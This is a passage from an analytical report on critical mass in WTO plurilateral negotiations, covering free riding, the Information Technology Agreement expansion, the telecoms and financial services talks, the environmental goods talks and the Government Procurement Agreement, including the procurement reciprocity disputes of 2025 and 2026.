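*Do countries free ride on MFN?* (Ludema and Mayda, 2009) also shows that the best workable arrangement brings only the largest exporters of each product into the talks. An exporter with 20 per cent of the trade affects the result about four times as much as one with 5 per cent and gains about four times as much from any cut. Its participation is therefore worth roughly sixteen times as much to the bargain. Coverage thresholds have a similar effect, since negotiators can reach 90 per cent coverage fastest by recruiting the biggest traders.

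The data do not record which countries bargained over which products, so Ludema and Mayda tested the theory indirectly. They measured how concentrated each product's exports were by adding up the squares of the exporters' market shares. Four exporters with a quarter of the trade each give 0.25, while twenty with 5 per cent each give 0.05. If the theory is right, tariffs should be lower on products with a few large exporters, and the difference should be greater where the importer has more power over world prices.

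Ludema and Mayda compared the tariffs that more than 30 WTO members charged in the late 1990s with the pattern of trade in 1993, near the end of the talks that created the WTO. The tariffs varied as predicted. In the published version of the study, Ludema and Mayda (2013) estimate that the talks had lowered these countries' average tariff by 22 to 27 per cent from the level they would have chosen without cooperating. The estimate does not measure how much further tariffs would have fallen without free riders.

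Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Ludema and Mayda report that earlier studies of American tariffs found signs of free riding, but that Bagwell and Staiger found none in the tariffs of countries that had recently joined the WTO. Some theorists doubt that the problem matters much under WTO rules. Ludema and Mayda reply that earlier studies did not account for differences in importers' market power. This is a fair point when the sample includes many small economies.

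The problem may also have eased since then. In *Dragons, Giants, Elephants and Mice*, Ludema and Mayda (2015) find that exports subject to MFN tariffs became more concentrated, on average, between 1993 and 2012. The main reason was the spread of free trade agreements, whose members no longer pay the MFN tariff on one another's goods. This leaves fewer exporters with an interest in each MFN tariff, and those that remain are more likely to bargain over it.

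These studies make it credible that free riding keeps tariffs up, but they do not give a threshold for the Information Technology Agreement, because its participants all cut their tariffs to zero together, on condition that enough others did, rather than compensating one importer at a time.

### Measuring the effects of the technology agreement

World exports of the products on the 1996 list nearly quadrupled, to about $2 trillion in 2020. But people would have bought more computers and telephones even without an agreement, so economists have had to separate the effect of the tariff cuts from the industry's growth.

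Most of this work concerns the first phase. Mann and Liu (2009) asked whether the agreement was one of a kind or a model for others. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn (2018) found that abolishing a tariff increased trade more than reducing it did. This may be because customs officers inspect shipments less often when no duty is due. Chochua and Iodice, who summarise this literature, add that earlier work found effects only in some smaller economies.

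Chochua and Iodice describe their study as the first of the 2015 expansion. They looked for an extra gain when countries cut tariffs together rather than separately. They expected one because exporters compare markets. If only the United States abolishes its tariff on a type of chip, sellers crowd into the American market, and the extra competition there offsets part of the gain. If Europe and China abolish theirs at the same time, sellers find better terms in all three markets, and each market imports more.

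Their data cover 50 members of the expansion and 176 non-members from 2012 to 2019. They compared imports of the liberalised products with imports of 151 similar, unliberalised products from ITIF's proposal for a third round. This let them test whether imports rose more after 2015 for members than for non-members, and more for the liberalised products than for the others. Imports of both groups of products had moved in parallel before the expansion.

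They first used over 12 million records of trade between pairs of countries to estimate "market access", which is roughly how much of a product a country imports in a given year after accounting for the strength of the exporters and the usual ties between importer and exporter. They then tested how much market access changed with tariffs, and how much further difference membership of the expansion made.

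| Source of the gain | Average change | Gain in market access (%) | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower applied tariffs | Down 3.8 points | 1.27 | 29 |
| Lower bound tariffs, so less uncertainty | Down 7.9 points | 1.06 | 25 |
| Acting together | Membership of the expansion | 2.00 | 46 |
| Total | | 4.33 | 100 |

The 46 per cent should be treated with caution because Chochua and Iodice did not observe coordination directly. They attribute to it all of members' gains on liberalised products that the tariff changes do not explain, so the figure would also include any other advantage those imports had after 2015. Their explanation also works through exporters, who sell to both members and non-members, but their method can detect only what members gained over non-members.

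The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.4 per cent for the 2 per cent gain from acting together. If the other two gains are held at their estimated values, that gain could be between a sixth and nearly three fifths of the total.

### The two-thirds estimate

To find out whether larger groups brought larger gains, Chochua and Iodice needed products that only some members had liberalised. They found them among the ten products that the 2015 agreement describes in words, for which each customs authority had to choose its own tariff lines. For polishing pads used in making semiconductor wafers, the United States chose a line for parts of chip-making machines, the EU and China chose one for technical textiles, and Canada chose both. Across the ten descriptions, countries chose lines under 147 customs codes. Only four countries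 liberalised the median code, while all 50 liberalised some others.

Customs officers probably did not make these choices with trade strategy in mind, so the comparison is more informative than most. Its weakness is that the new product may be only a small part of the trade under a code that just one or two countries chose. Imports under that code would then hardly react, whatever the size of the group. Chochua and Iodice add a control for codes that countries liberalised only in part, but they cannot tell from their data how large that part was.

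They found that the gain from acting together increased with the share of world imports that the liberalising countries bought. It also increased with the number of those countries, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. That gives some support to counting trade instead of heads. If S is the other liberalising countries' share of world imports of the product, the estimated gain from acting together is zero when

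−0.129 + 0.254 × ln(1 + S) = 0.

The gain is zero when ln(1 + S) = 0.129/0.254 ≈ 0.508, which makes S about 0.66. Chochua and Iodice conclude that the gain becomes positive once the group has about two-thirds of world imports, well below the customary 80 per cent. The same formula gives a loss of about 2.6 per cent at a share of 50 per cent and a gain of 2.3 per cent at 82 per cent, which is roughly the members' actual share.

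The formula covers only the effect of acting together, not the direct benefits of lower and more certain tariffs, which add about 2.3 per cent. With those included, total market access improves once the share reaches about 52 per cent.

Chochua and Iodice give no confidence interval for the two-thirds figure. Readers cannot work one out from the standard errors of the two coefficients, because the errors are correlated and the paper does not report how closely. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published results whether the threshold is really below 80 per cent. One table is meant to show the results with standard errors calculated in other ways, but it repeats figures from an earlier table, apparently by mistake.

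The paper's other estimates suggest that the figure depends on the equation used and the countries included. The equation that gives 0.66 has a separate term for codes that countries chose from the written descriptions, and the threshold for those codes is 0.55 when that term is included. A version without the term gives 0.61. Versions that leave out the United States and China, or India, or the six governments that proposed the expansion, give between 0.57 and 0.61. All of these are below 0.8, but they come from largely the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's list of members also omits the United Kingdom, which the EU's schedule then covered, so the non-members may include a large importer that was cutting its tariffs.

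Chochua and Iodice warn that their threshold is "not a legal or welfare benchmark". It marks the point at which acting together starts to increase trade, not the point at which a government finds it worthwhile to join. In the ten-country example, the second point depended on what each government lost by opening its market, and Chochua and Iodice did not measure such losses. A larger increase in trade also doesn't make outsiders' free riding more acceptable to the participants. A group with two-thirds of world imports might see its trade grow and still refuse to give free access to countries with the remaining third.

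They also simulated what would have happened to import prices if tariffs had stayed at their 2015 levels. The expansion lowered members' import prices for the covered products by an average of 1.43 percentage points, reaching about 2 points by 2019, while non-members' prices fell by only 0.04 points. They credit the fall to coordination alone in their conclusion, but the simulation also removes the tariff cuts, so it measures the effect of the whole expansion.

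The price results support the view that countries benefit from their own tariff cuts, since India and the other non-members gained almost nothing as buyers. The results overstate members' net gain, because the simulation does not count the tariff revenue that members gave up. The simulation also holds every country's output fixed, so it cannot show how much non-members gained by selling more in members' markets, which is the gain that makes governments worry about free riding.

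## Talks on telecoms, financial services and environmental goods

Share of world trade is a useful test for critical mass when all participants make the same promise, as when members of the Information Technology Agreement cut tariffs to zero. In services, each government writes its own promises, so a government can join while offering very little. To negotiators on telecommunications and financial services in the 1990s, "critical mass" meant that there were enough offers and that they were good enough, and the United States largely decided for itself whether this was so. Talks on environmental goods from 2014 also aimed at a critical mass, but the participants could not agree on which goods to include.

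### Basic telecommunications

When talks on basic telecommunications opened in May 1994, in many countries a single company, often state-owned, still ran the telephone network. "Basic" meant carrying voice or data unchanged from sender to receiver, not services such as voice mail. Governments could choose whether to take part, and ministers had set a deadline of 30 April 1996. The United States offered to open most of its market to foreign companies if a critical mass of other governments made sufficient offers.

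The participants could easily have met a threshold based on market share. In October 1995, when only ten of them had made offers, they already accounted for over 90 per cent of world telecoms revenue, as the Geneva journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan (1995) reported in *Basic Telecom Negotiators Stress Multilateral Accord*.

The United States instead counted only the markets whose offers it found acceptable. Thirty-six hours before the deadline, it announced that there was no critical mass and blamed Canada, Malaysia and Indonesia in particular, according to European Voice (1996). Spector (1998) writes in *The World Trade Organization Agreement on Telecommunications* that American negotiators considered 36 of the 47 offers inadequate. In a law thesis, *A 'Critical Mass' Approach to Negotiations in the WTO*, Adeyemi (2021) quotes them as saying that more than 40 per cent of world revenue lay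 outside the acceptable offers.

Under the MFN rule, the United States would have had to admit carriers from countries that kept their own markets closed. American companies worried particularly about what they called one-way bypass. A carrier that sent a call abroad paid the foreign carrier to complete it. If only the American market was open, a foreign monopoly could set up there and deliver its own calls without paying an American carrier, while still collecting payment for every call from the United States. MCI's chairman, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Telecom Trade Agreement Blocked by U.S. Stance*, put the existing American deficit on these payments at $4 billion a year.

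The WTO's Director-General, Renato Ruggiero, persuaded governments to keep the existing offers on the table and extend the talks to 15 February 1997. They attached the offers to a protocol and allowed themselves a month early in 1997 to revise them. By the WTO's count, governments improved 32 of the 34 offers of April 1996 and added 23 new ones. (One offer covered all the EU states.)

| | April 1996 | February 1997 |
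|---|---|---|
| Governments covered by offers | 48 | 71 |
| Governments making commitments on regulation | 44 | 63 |
| Governments adopting the common regulatory text | 31 | 57 |

The new offers also went further. In *The WTO deal on basic telecommunications* (1997), William Drake says that governments had earlier promised mostly what their own laws already allowed. During the extension, many agreed to open their markets further, although developing countries often did so in stages. Mexico, for example, raised its limit on foreign ownership from 30 to 49 per cent. Eli Noam replies in the same paper that most of the changes were coming anyway and that the deal could even slow some of them.

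The United States did not get everything it asked for. India and Malaysia promised to allow less foreign ownership than their laws already permitted, according to Spector. In her *Statement* to Congress on the agreement (1997), the American trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, still complained of Canada's restrictions on foreign investment. The United States kept restrictions too, including a 20 per cent limit on direct foreign investment, though foreigners could hold more indirectly.

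The WTO (1997) reported that the final agreement covered 69 governments, whose markets produced over 91 per cent of world telecoms revenue in 1995. That figure includes each country's whole market, however little its government had promised. It therefore can't be compared with the American complaint about 40 per cent of revenue, or used to measure how much the offers had improved.

As the February deadline approached, WTO officials and negotiators agreed that there would be no deal without the United States, Raghavan reported in *Telecom Talks Depend on US Assessments* (1997). The United States used that position mainly to demand more from other participants. It worried less about free riding by countries outside the talks than by participants with weak offers. The United States, Japan and the EU together already had 75 per cent of the industry's revenue, but negotiators expected much of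 its growth to come from developing countries, so Malaysia and Indonesia mattered.

### How the telecoms results became binding

The Fourth Protocol to the GATS added each government's commitments to its services schedule. A schedule can limit the number or ownership of foreign companies, allow them to be treated less favourably than domestic firms, and set later starting dates for some commitments.

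A new telephone company needs its customers to be able to call those of the old monopoly, so a legal right to enter the market was not enough. The negotiators drew up a common text on regulation, known as the Reference Paper. It requires a dominant company to connect its rivals' calls at rates based on cost, and requires the regulator to be independent of the companies. The text binds only governments that wrote it into their schedules as an additional commitment. Mexico had done so, and in 2004 a WTO panel found that it had broken those commitments.

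The agreement was open, but members could reserve some exceptions to equal treatment, and nine governments did. The American exception covered satellite television and digital audio services and followed a dispute with Canada.

The telecoms protocol does not contain the critical mass of 90 per cent that Adeyemi says the agreement needed. It was to take effect on 1 January 1998 if all the governments concerned had accepted it; otherwise, those that had accepted could decide what to do. Fifteen governments missed the deadline for acceptance. After talks in January, the others put the protocol into effect on 5 February without the thirteen that had still not ratified, some of which had given assurances. The thirteen had only 4 per cent of the world market, so waiting for them would have held up the agreement for little extra coverage.

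The number of WTO members with telecoms commitments had grown to 108 by 2021. As with the technology agreement, much of the growth came from countries joining the WTO.

### Financial services and the deal without the United States

Talks on banking, insurance and securities followed a similar course, except that the other governments went ahead for a time without the United States. Ministers had extended these talks to 30 June 1995. Under the WTO's *Decision on Financial Services*, members could at that point improve, modify or withdraw their commitments without compensating anyone.

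On 29 June the United States announced that it would protect the existing business of foreign financial firms but take an MFN exemption for new entrants and new activities. New firms would need a special deal with the US government, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin told senators that under equal treatment "the few closed markets would be able to free-ride" on the commitments of others. Equal treatment would also prevent the United States from refusing a country's banks until that country admitted American ones.

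The EU proposed that the remaining governments put their best offers into a temporary agreement. Egypt, India and Pakistan sought something in return, linking the deal to progress on letting their workers provide services abroad, Raghavan wrote in *A 17-Month Interim Financial Deal Gets "Majority" Support* (1995). On 28 July governments approved an interim accord, which 29 members, counting the EU as one, agreed to sign. It was to run from July 1996 to November 1997, according to Raghavan's *Financial Services Deal Formally Approved* (1995).

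When it ended, members would have 60 days to change their offers or take exemptions of their own. This partly substituted for a coverage threshold, because a government could open its market without American participation and reconsider two years later if the United States still had not joined.

The United States had objected to free riding, but it could now free ride on the interim commitments. These benefited all WTO members, so American banks and insurers could use them, while the United States kept the right to turn away new firms from the countries that had made them.

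Talks resumed in 1997. On 12 December, the last day, the United States offered to drop its limits on new entrants if other governments improved their terms, and 15 governments submitted new or better offers that day. The Americans held out past the midnight deadline because of problems with Malaysia's offer, according to The Irish Times' *Negotiators in Geneva clinch historic deal*. The final package contained 71 national offers, compared with serious offers from only 45 other countries in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997).

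The financial services agreement took effect in March 1999. By then 102 WTO members had commitments in the sector, some unchanged from earlier talks. Adeyemi describes this as a critical mass of 98 per cent, but as she words it, the figure is a share of the WTO members active in the sector, not of trade. Financial services are also hard to measure, because many barriers are in domestic regulation.

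The United States refused a deal in 1995 largely because it was concerned about free riding. The outcome in 1997 depended more on what the participants demanded of one another. The American delay was one reason that offers improved, and another may have been the Asian financial crisis, which began that year. Governments in the region hoped that binding promises to foreign investors would calm the markets, and Barshefsky and Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, both thought the crisis had prompted some of the concessions. The American financial industry, which had refused to support a deal in 1995, had also changed its position.

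### Why waiting worked for the United States

Delay is most useful to a participant that an agreement cannot do without. The telecoms agreement could start without the thirteen participants that ratified late, but the American market was too large to leave out permanently.

Even for a large participant, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a better deal outweighs the risk of losing the present one. Suppose a government values the current package at 10 and expects an improved one to be worth 14. If it waits, the talks collapse with probability q, leaving it with nothing. The expected value of waiting is then 14(1 − q), which is more than 10 only if q is below about 29 per cent.

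If the others put their existing offers into effect anyway, the government gets 6 even if it never joins. The expected value of waiting becomes 14(1 − q) + 6q, or 14 − 8q, and waiting is the better choice whenever the risk of collapse is below 50 per cent. The interim finance agreement gave the United States a fallback of this kind. The EU had good reason to rescue the offers, but doing so meant the United States had less to lose by holding out for more.

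In telecoms the benefits did not start early, but Ruggiero's extension kept the offers open. This lowered the risk of collapse but did not eliminate it. In November 1996 the British official who chaired the talks called them "the last chance for an accord in this century", according to SUNS's *Group on Basic Telecommunications (GBT) Negotiating an Agreement* (1996).

Other governments can wait too. A country that expects further demands from Washington has little reason to make its best offer early, which may partly explain why so many finance offers arrived on the last day. If several large participants wait, they may not learn how much their positions differ until there is no time left to negotiate.

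### The environmental goods talks

At Davos in January 2014, 14 WTO members announced plans to liberalize trade in goods that benefit the environment. *The role of an environmental goods agreement* quotes their statement that the deal "would take effect once a critical mass of WTO members participates". The 14 members did not give a percentage for the critical mass.

Negotiations opened in July. The group eventually grew to 18 participants representing 46 WTO members, according to *Environmental Goods Agreement* by the American think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies). They included the United States, the EU, China, Japan and South Korea, but not India or Brazil. The WTO put annual world trade in environmental goods, including trade by non-participants, at more than $1 trillion.

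The participants wanted zero tariffs, as in the technology agreement, so the quality of commitments was less of a problem than in services. But they had no agreed definition of an environmental good. They started with 54 products on which Asia-Pacific governments had already promised tariff cuts, and the list grew to about 300. Each addition could help one participant's exporters at the expense of another's producers.

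The best-known dispute was over bicycles. China argued that they were plainly environmental goods because they produce no emissions. The EU feared that cheap imports would damage its manufacturers, according to CSIS's *Beyond Bicycles*. Fox News (2016) reported that Canada and New Zealand also disagreed with Japan and Taiwan about sustainable timber.

Ministers met in Geneva on 3 and 4 December 2016 but failed to finish the agreement. Cecilia Malmström, the EU trade commissioner, blamed a list of products that China had submitted too late for negotiators to work on. "We were too far away from each other," she said in a report carried by Fortune (2016). Unnamed sources told Inside Trade that the list arrived on the last day and was far from the position the others were converging on (*Key lawmaker, EU and industry all blame China for torpedoing EGA deal*, 2016).

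China's commerce ministry said China had made great efforts to be flexible and to address the other participants' main concerns. The American and European co-chairs' official *Statement of Ambassador Michael Froman and Commissioner Cecilia Malmström* (2016) was more diplomatic than Malmström's remarks. It said many participants had "engaged constructively" and would now consult their capitals.

The evidence that China's list came late is fairly strong, but it is less clear that the list alone caused the failure. Malmström, who chaired the meeting, also represented one side of the bicycle dispute, and CONEBI (2016), the European bicycle industry's association, said that the EU had firmly opposed including bicycles. CSIS says that the Americans were reluctant to sign something that voters might see as helping China, and that negotiators expected Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election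 a month earlier, to withdraw from any agreement. Governments that expected this had little reason to make a painful concession.

Disputes between participants stopped the deal. Free riding still mattered, because China, the EU and the United States were too large for the others to leave out as free riders. When the technology agreement was expanded a year earlier, China had won extra time to phase out its tariffs. This time it gained nothing from presenting its demands late. The others had little to gain by extending the deadline, because the American administration was about to change.

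Malmström said participants would renew their efforts in 2017, but they set no date. CSIS saw an opening when Joe Biden became president in 2021 with climate change high on his agenda. Governments do not appear to have revived the tariff talks since. In February 2026 the WTO's environment committee agreed to a trial in which members voluntarily share information about their climate measures, according to EIN Presswire's *WTO members consider enhanced transparency on trade and climate measures* (2026). In March a coalition of trade ministers from 63 WTO members adopted a "menu of voluntary actions" on trade and climate, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Neither the trial nor the menu commits members to cut tariffs.

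## The Government Procurement Agreement and benefits kept to members

In the talks on technology, telecoms, finance and environmental goods, governments worried about free riding. The Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) largely avoids this because its parties have no obligations under it to firms from non-member countries. A small group can therefore start such an agreement and let others join later.

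In the earlier example of ten equal countries, a country that opened its market lost 6 units a year and gave each of the other nine 1 unit. Suppose a country can now open its market to only some partners, and loses two-thirds of a unit for each one it lets in. Two countries that open to each other each gain 1 unit and lose two-thirds, for a net gain of one-third. With k members, each member's net gain is (k − 1)/3 units a year, and outsiders get nothing.

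| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 0 | 18.67 |
| 10 | 3 | (no outsiders) | 30 |

A closed agreement benefits its members even when there are only two, so it needs no threshold, and any outsider would do better by joining. But until every country joins, it is worth less in total than an open agreement. With eight members, the open agreement produces 24 units for the ten countries, while the closed one produces fewer than 19 because the two outsiders can't sell in the markets the eight members have opened to each other.

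This depends on each member's loss rising with the number of partners. If a single foreign competitor caused all the damage, each member would lose the full 6 units immediately, and nobody would gain until there were eight members, just as in the open agreement. Exclusion would still stop free riding, since a ninth country would net 2 units by joining and nothing by staying out. But each of the first eight would want assurance that the others would join, which a threshold could provide.

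### Why governments may favour their own suppliers

Ordinary WTO rules let governments discriminate when they buy for their own use. The GATT exempts goods that public bodies buy for governmental purposes and not for commercial resale, and the GATS has a similar exemption for services. A health ministry can therefore buy its ambulances only from domestic manufacturers. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* describes the exemption as complete, but if the ministry imports an ambulance, the customs duty must still stay within the limits in the country's tariff schedule.

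The exemption also lets governments discriminate between foreign suppliers. If Norway opens its road-building contracts to Japanese firms, the MFN rule does not require it to open them to Brazilian firms.

### What each party opens

Herman (2021) describes the obligations as "bottom up", meaning that they apply only to the public bodies and kinds of purchase that a party has listed. Separate lists cover central government; states, provinces and cities; and other bodies such as utilities. Further lists cover goods, services and construction work. If a listed ministry buys a service that its government has not listed, the agreement does not apply to that purchase.

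A contract must also reach a minimum value. The parties set these values in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit of account based on several major currencies. For central government, most parties use 130,000 SDRs for goods and services and 5 million for construction, very roughly $180,000 and $7 million. The values for other public bodies are usually higher. Each party fixes the values in its own currency for two years at a time, most recently for 2026 and 2027, according to EIN Presswire's *Government Procurement Agreement thresholds updated for 2026–2027*.

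A country's membership in the GPA can determine whether its companies win American government contracts. Under the Buy American Act, federal civilian agencies normally add 20 to 30 per cent to the price of a foreign product when they compare bids. If a Japanese product costs $1 million and an American one $1.1 million, an agency treats the Japanese price as at least $1.2 million and buys the American product when the GPA does not apply. When it does apply, the agency has to compare the actual prices and buys the Japanese product.

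A product from a country without such an agreement usually can't compete for a contract at or above the minimum value at any price, as Mondaq's *President Trump Directs Removal Of Canadian Products From Federal Procurement* explains. Below that value it faces only the price penalty, so American law treats outsiders more harshly on the larger contracts, where members have a right to equal treatment. Congress adopted the ban in the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, partly to encourage other countries to join.

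Parties can also withhold part of their coverage from a particular partner. The United States had listed 37 of its states but withheld this coverage from Canada, whose provinces had accepted no obligations. The exception became expensive for Canadian firms in 2009, when Congress responded to the financial crisis with a large spending programme that favoured American goods. The programme had to respect US treaty obligations, but states did much of the spending, and the United States had no obligations to Canada on state purchases. Johnson, in *Buy American And Economic Relations With Canada*, writes that the exception was "not unreasonable" on the American side.

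The two governments settled within a year. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of the United States*, each gave the other access to purchasing by its listed states or provinces from 16 February 2010. Canada opened purchasing it had kept closed for years because it had been excluded, although it took an unusual burst of American spending to bring this about.

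### Complaints by firms and by governments

Discrimination in procurement is harder to detect than a broken tariff promise, because a ministry can write the technical requirements to suit a local supplier and only the losing bidder may notice. Article XVIII of the agreement therefore requires each party to let suppliers challenge its purchasing decisions before a domestic court or another impartial domestic body. A supplier does not have to persuade its own government to bring a WTO case, which could last longer than the contract. Its compensation may be small, though, since a party may limit it to the cost of preparing the bid or bringing the complaint.

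Governments can also limit the right to complain about procurement decisions to suppliers from member countries. In Canada, the Canadian International Trade Tribunal hears these complaints. The Government of Canada (2025) amended the rules to state that only Canadian suppliers and those from countries with procurement commitments under a trade agreement may file one. The tribunal was already applying this limit.

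Governments can also take one another to WTO dispute settlement, but a losing party can now stall the case by appealing. A party that wants to shorten its lists of covered procurement must notify the others, which may object. If consultations fail, Article XIX of the revised agreement allows an objecting party to withdraw "substantially equivalent coverage". It can withdraw this coverage from the party that cut its lists and keep its commitments to the other members. A participant in an open agreement has no comparable way to close its market to one participant that breaks its commitments while keeping it open to everyone else.

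### Entry into force and present size

The 1994 version of the GPA took effect on a fixed date, 1 January 1996, for the governments that had accepted it. The 2012 revision was instead set to take effect once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. There were fifteen parties, counting the EU as one, so ten acceptances were enough. The revised text took effect on 6 April 2014, but only for the parties that had accepted it. The others stayed under the 1994 text until they accepted the revision.

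Liechtenstein's acceptance counted as much as the EU's. In principle, ten of the smaller parties could have brought the new text into force without the EU or the United States, which would have been impossible under a test based on the value of purchasing. The parties could safely give each acceptance equal weight because a large government that did not accept the revision would not get the extra access it offered.

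The agreement now has 22 parties, which account for 49 of the WTO's 166 members, more than half of them through the EU. The WTO estimates the purchasing they have opened at $1.7 trillion a year, according to EIN Presswire, and says that governments typically spend about 15 per cent of national output on procurement. World output is somewhat above $110 trillion, which would put the world's public purchasing at about $17 trillion, and the agreement covers roughly a tenth of that. The calculation is crude, but a coverage requirement anywhere near 90 per cent would have kept the agreement from starting.

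The parties have added little to this coverage by negotiating among themselves. They were supposed to open talks on expanding it three years after the revised text took effect, but had not done so by late 2025. Jean Heilman Grier, a former American procurement negotiator, reports this in Djaghe's *WTO Procurement Agreement Modest Developments in 2025*.

### Joining by negotiation

A government that applies to join the GPA has to offer its own lists, whereas one that wants to join the Information Technology Agreement knows most of its obligations in advance, because the product lists and the zero tariff are the same for everyone. According to the WTO, a GPA applicant sends its application to the Director-General and then holds consultations with the existing parties one by one. All the parties must be satisfied before their committee invites the applicant to join.

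This gives each party a chance to hold out for more. World Trade Scanner's *Costa Rica’s and Albania’s Accessions to the GPA 2012 Edge Closer* (2025) reported that Costa Rica submitted what it called a "final" offer in January 2025. Costa Rica then revised this offer in May and again in June. Albania also made a final offer that January, but neither country had joined by the end of the year. According to Djaghe, one party still had concerns about Costa Rica and two had concerns about Albania, but the committee did not say what they were.

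Neither country is a large buyer, so the parties lose little by making them wait. In the ten-country example, a newcomer brings each member only a third of a unit, but it gets none of the gains it hoped for until it joins. The parties can use this difference to demand wide coverage from small applicants, though the approach has worked less well on China.

### China's application

Members of the GPA tried to get China to join when it entered the WTO in 2001. Anderson recounts in a Cambridge University Press volume that China refused to accept membership as a condition of entry and promised only to open negotiations by making an offer "as soon as possible". China applied to join in December 2007.

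China's offers improved slowly. At the end of 2010 it agreed to include provincial bodies in its next offer (WTO, *Agreement on Government Procurement*, 2011). Its 2011 offer was the first to cover provinces and cities (WTO, *Government Procurement Agreement*, 2012). In October 2019 it offered more services and all construction services. It also proposed to apply the agreement's standard minimum values to the goods and services in its offer, but only after a transition period, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019).

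Existing parties had several objections. China's state sector is very large and its procurement rules are complicated, so a list of ministries could leave out much of the buying that foreign firms care about. China also wanted transitional measures that the GPA reserves for developing countries. According to Djaghe, the chairman of a WTO review of China's trade policy noted concerns that important sectors were closed to foreign firms and that Chinese bodies were being encouraged to buy fewer imported high-tech inputs. If that encouragement continued after China joined, foreign firms might have a legal right to bid but seldom win.

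In September 2025 China announced that it would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in WTO negotiations, and it indicated that its next GPA offer would reflect this. That could remove one of the obstacles. By December 2025, however, China had made no new offer since 2019, and the size of its state sector remained as much of an obstacle as before.

While negotiating its entry to the WTO, China accepted the technology agreement's zero tariffs but refused to commit itself to joining the GPA. Other governments had considerable leverage when they made both demands, so China's different responses probably reflect the effects at home. Cheaper imported chips helped Chinese factories that assembled electronics for export, whereas foreign bidders for public contracts would have competed with state firms.

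Exclusion gives a government a reason to join the agreement only if the contracts its firms could win abroad are worth more than the business they would lose at home. A country with a small public sector can gain access to a very large market by opening a modest one, but China would have to open one of the largest in the world. Exclusion has kept China negotiating for nearly nineteen years since it applied, but has not been enough to make it join. India and Brazil are not members either.

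If the GPA had a coverage threshold that required it to include most of the world's public purchasing before it could start, the parties would have had to settle with China first, and China could have used that position to obtain a weaker agreement for everyone. Under the closed agreement, the parties could open their markets to one another while China's talks dragged on. But they gave up access to Chinese contracts, and the longer they do business without it, the less urgent a compromise may seem.

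### What the value of covered purchasing leaves out

The $1.7 trillion in covered purchasing includes contracts won by domestic firms, so it doesn't measure how much business foreign firms have gained. Officials often cite the value of covered purchasing as a sign of success. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2024) credits the agreement with opening opportunities "worth trillions of U.S. dollars annually" to foreign competition.

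The agreement's effect on foreign purchasing is the difference between what governments now buy from abroad and what they would have bought without it. A simple comparison of members with non-members would exaggerate this effect if governments that already bought a lot from abroad were more willing to join. Comparing a government's purchases before and after it joined would be more informative, as would comparing contracts just above the minimum value at which the agreement applies with similar ones just below it.

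Even then, the records may list a contract that a German company wins through its Canadian subsidiary as a sale by a Canadian firm, and a domestic winner may supply imported machines. The parties have had a programme on collecting and reporting statistics since 2014, but Djaghe notes that their committee has released only a handful of documents from this and its other work programmes. A decision in November 2025 to publish more of them may make the question easier to study.

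Disputes between governments provide some indirect evidence that some contracts are valuable to some exporters. Canada is unlikely to have opened its provinces' procurement in 2010 in exchange for access that its firms could not use. But this doesn't show how many more foreign goods governments buy because of the agreement.

### Keeping outsiders out

The GPA allows its members to exclude outside firms but does not require them to. A government that turns away the cheapest bidder pays more for its roads or computers, so it may free-ride by letting everyone bid and relying on other members to exclude outsiders. If enough members do this, firms from countries outside the agreement can still sell to them, and those countries have less reason to join.

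The Trump administration objected to such openness in an April 2025 report on its trade policy, arguing that American firms find it harder to compete when other parties admit bidders from countries without commitments. A headline on Djaghe summed up the report's advice as "Modify the WTO Procurement Agreement or Withdraw". So far the United States has stayed in the agreement and asked its partners to be stricter.

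In November 2025 South Korea agreed that procurement obligations should benefit only countries that have made the same commitments. Switzerland and Liechtenstein expressed similar intentions for central government purchasing. In February 2026 Taiwan promised to prohibit covered central government purchases from most countries outside such agreements, with exceptions including the least developed countries. None of these deals was yet in operation in April 2026, according to Djaghe's *US Reciprocal Trade Framework Agreements Procurement*. Djaghe speculates that the United States may be seeking the same promise from Costa Rica and Albania before it lets them join.

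Canada has moved in the same direction for its own reasons. The Government of Canada's *Canada's new government implements interim reciprocal procurement to protect Canadian businesses* (2025) announced a policy that, from July 2025, excluded suppliers from countries it does not define as trading partners. The policy covers new non-defence contracts worth more than 10,000 Canadian dollars, with some exceptions. Djaghe's *Canada Embraces Buy Canadian Procurement Policies* describes the earlier system as open by default.

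The EU may follow. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would allow, and in some cases require, public buyers to restrict tenders to firms from the EU and from countries to which it has procurement commitments. Buyers would decide this tender by tender, so an American company could have a right to bid for one contract but not the next, as Legal 500's *EU Public Procurement Is Changing* (2026) explains. Buyers can already exclude firms without such rights, and the proposal would set common rules for doing so. Legal 500 does not expect the rules to apply before 2029 or 2030.

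These measures make membership more valuable. But a government used to choosing between foreign suppliers may also start to exclude members. Canada went on to give preference to Canadian goods and suppliers in federal purchasing. In March 2026 the United States, the EU, Japan and four other parties complained that this was inconsistent with the GPA. Canada replied that it was responding to exceptional challenges in world trade and that GPA suppliers still had access. This reply does not explain how a preference for its own firms can be equal treatment.

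President Trump responded on 16 September by signing *Restoring Reciprocity in Government Procurement* (White House, 2026), a memorandum that directs officials to take all lawful steps to remove or restrict Canadian products in federal civilian purchasing. The White House budget office and the US Trade Representative are to identify the products, according to *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement* (Edwards, 2026). The memorandum does not remove any products by itself, and it allows access to be restored if Canada changes its policy.

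The GPA gives the United States no clear right to do this. Even if Canada is breaking the agreement, a party has to go through WTO dispute settlement before it can retaliate, according to Mondaq. The agreement's essential security exception would be hard to invoke for a measure that leaves out defence purchases and is expressly about reciprocity. The American government could still take Canada off its list of eligible countries. Canadian products would then be in much the same position as Chinese ones for federal civilian contracts above the minimum value.

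## The e-commerce agreement and the consent of non-participants

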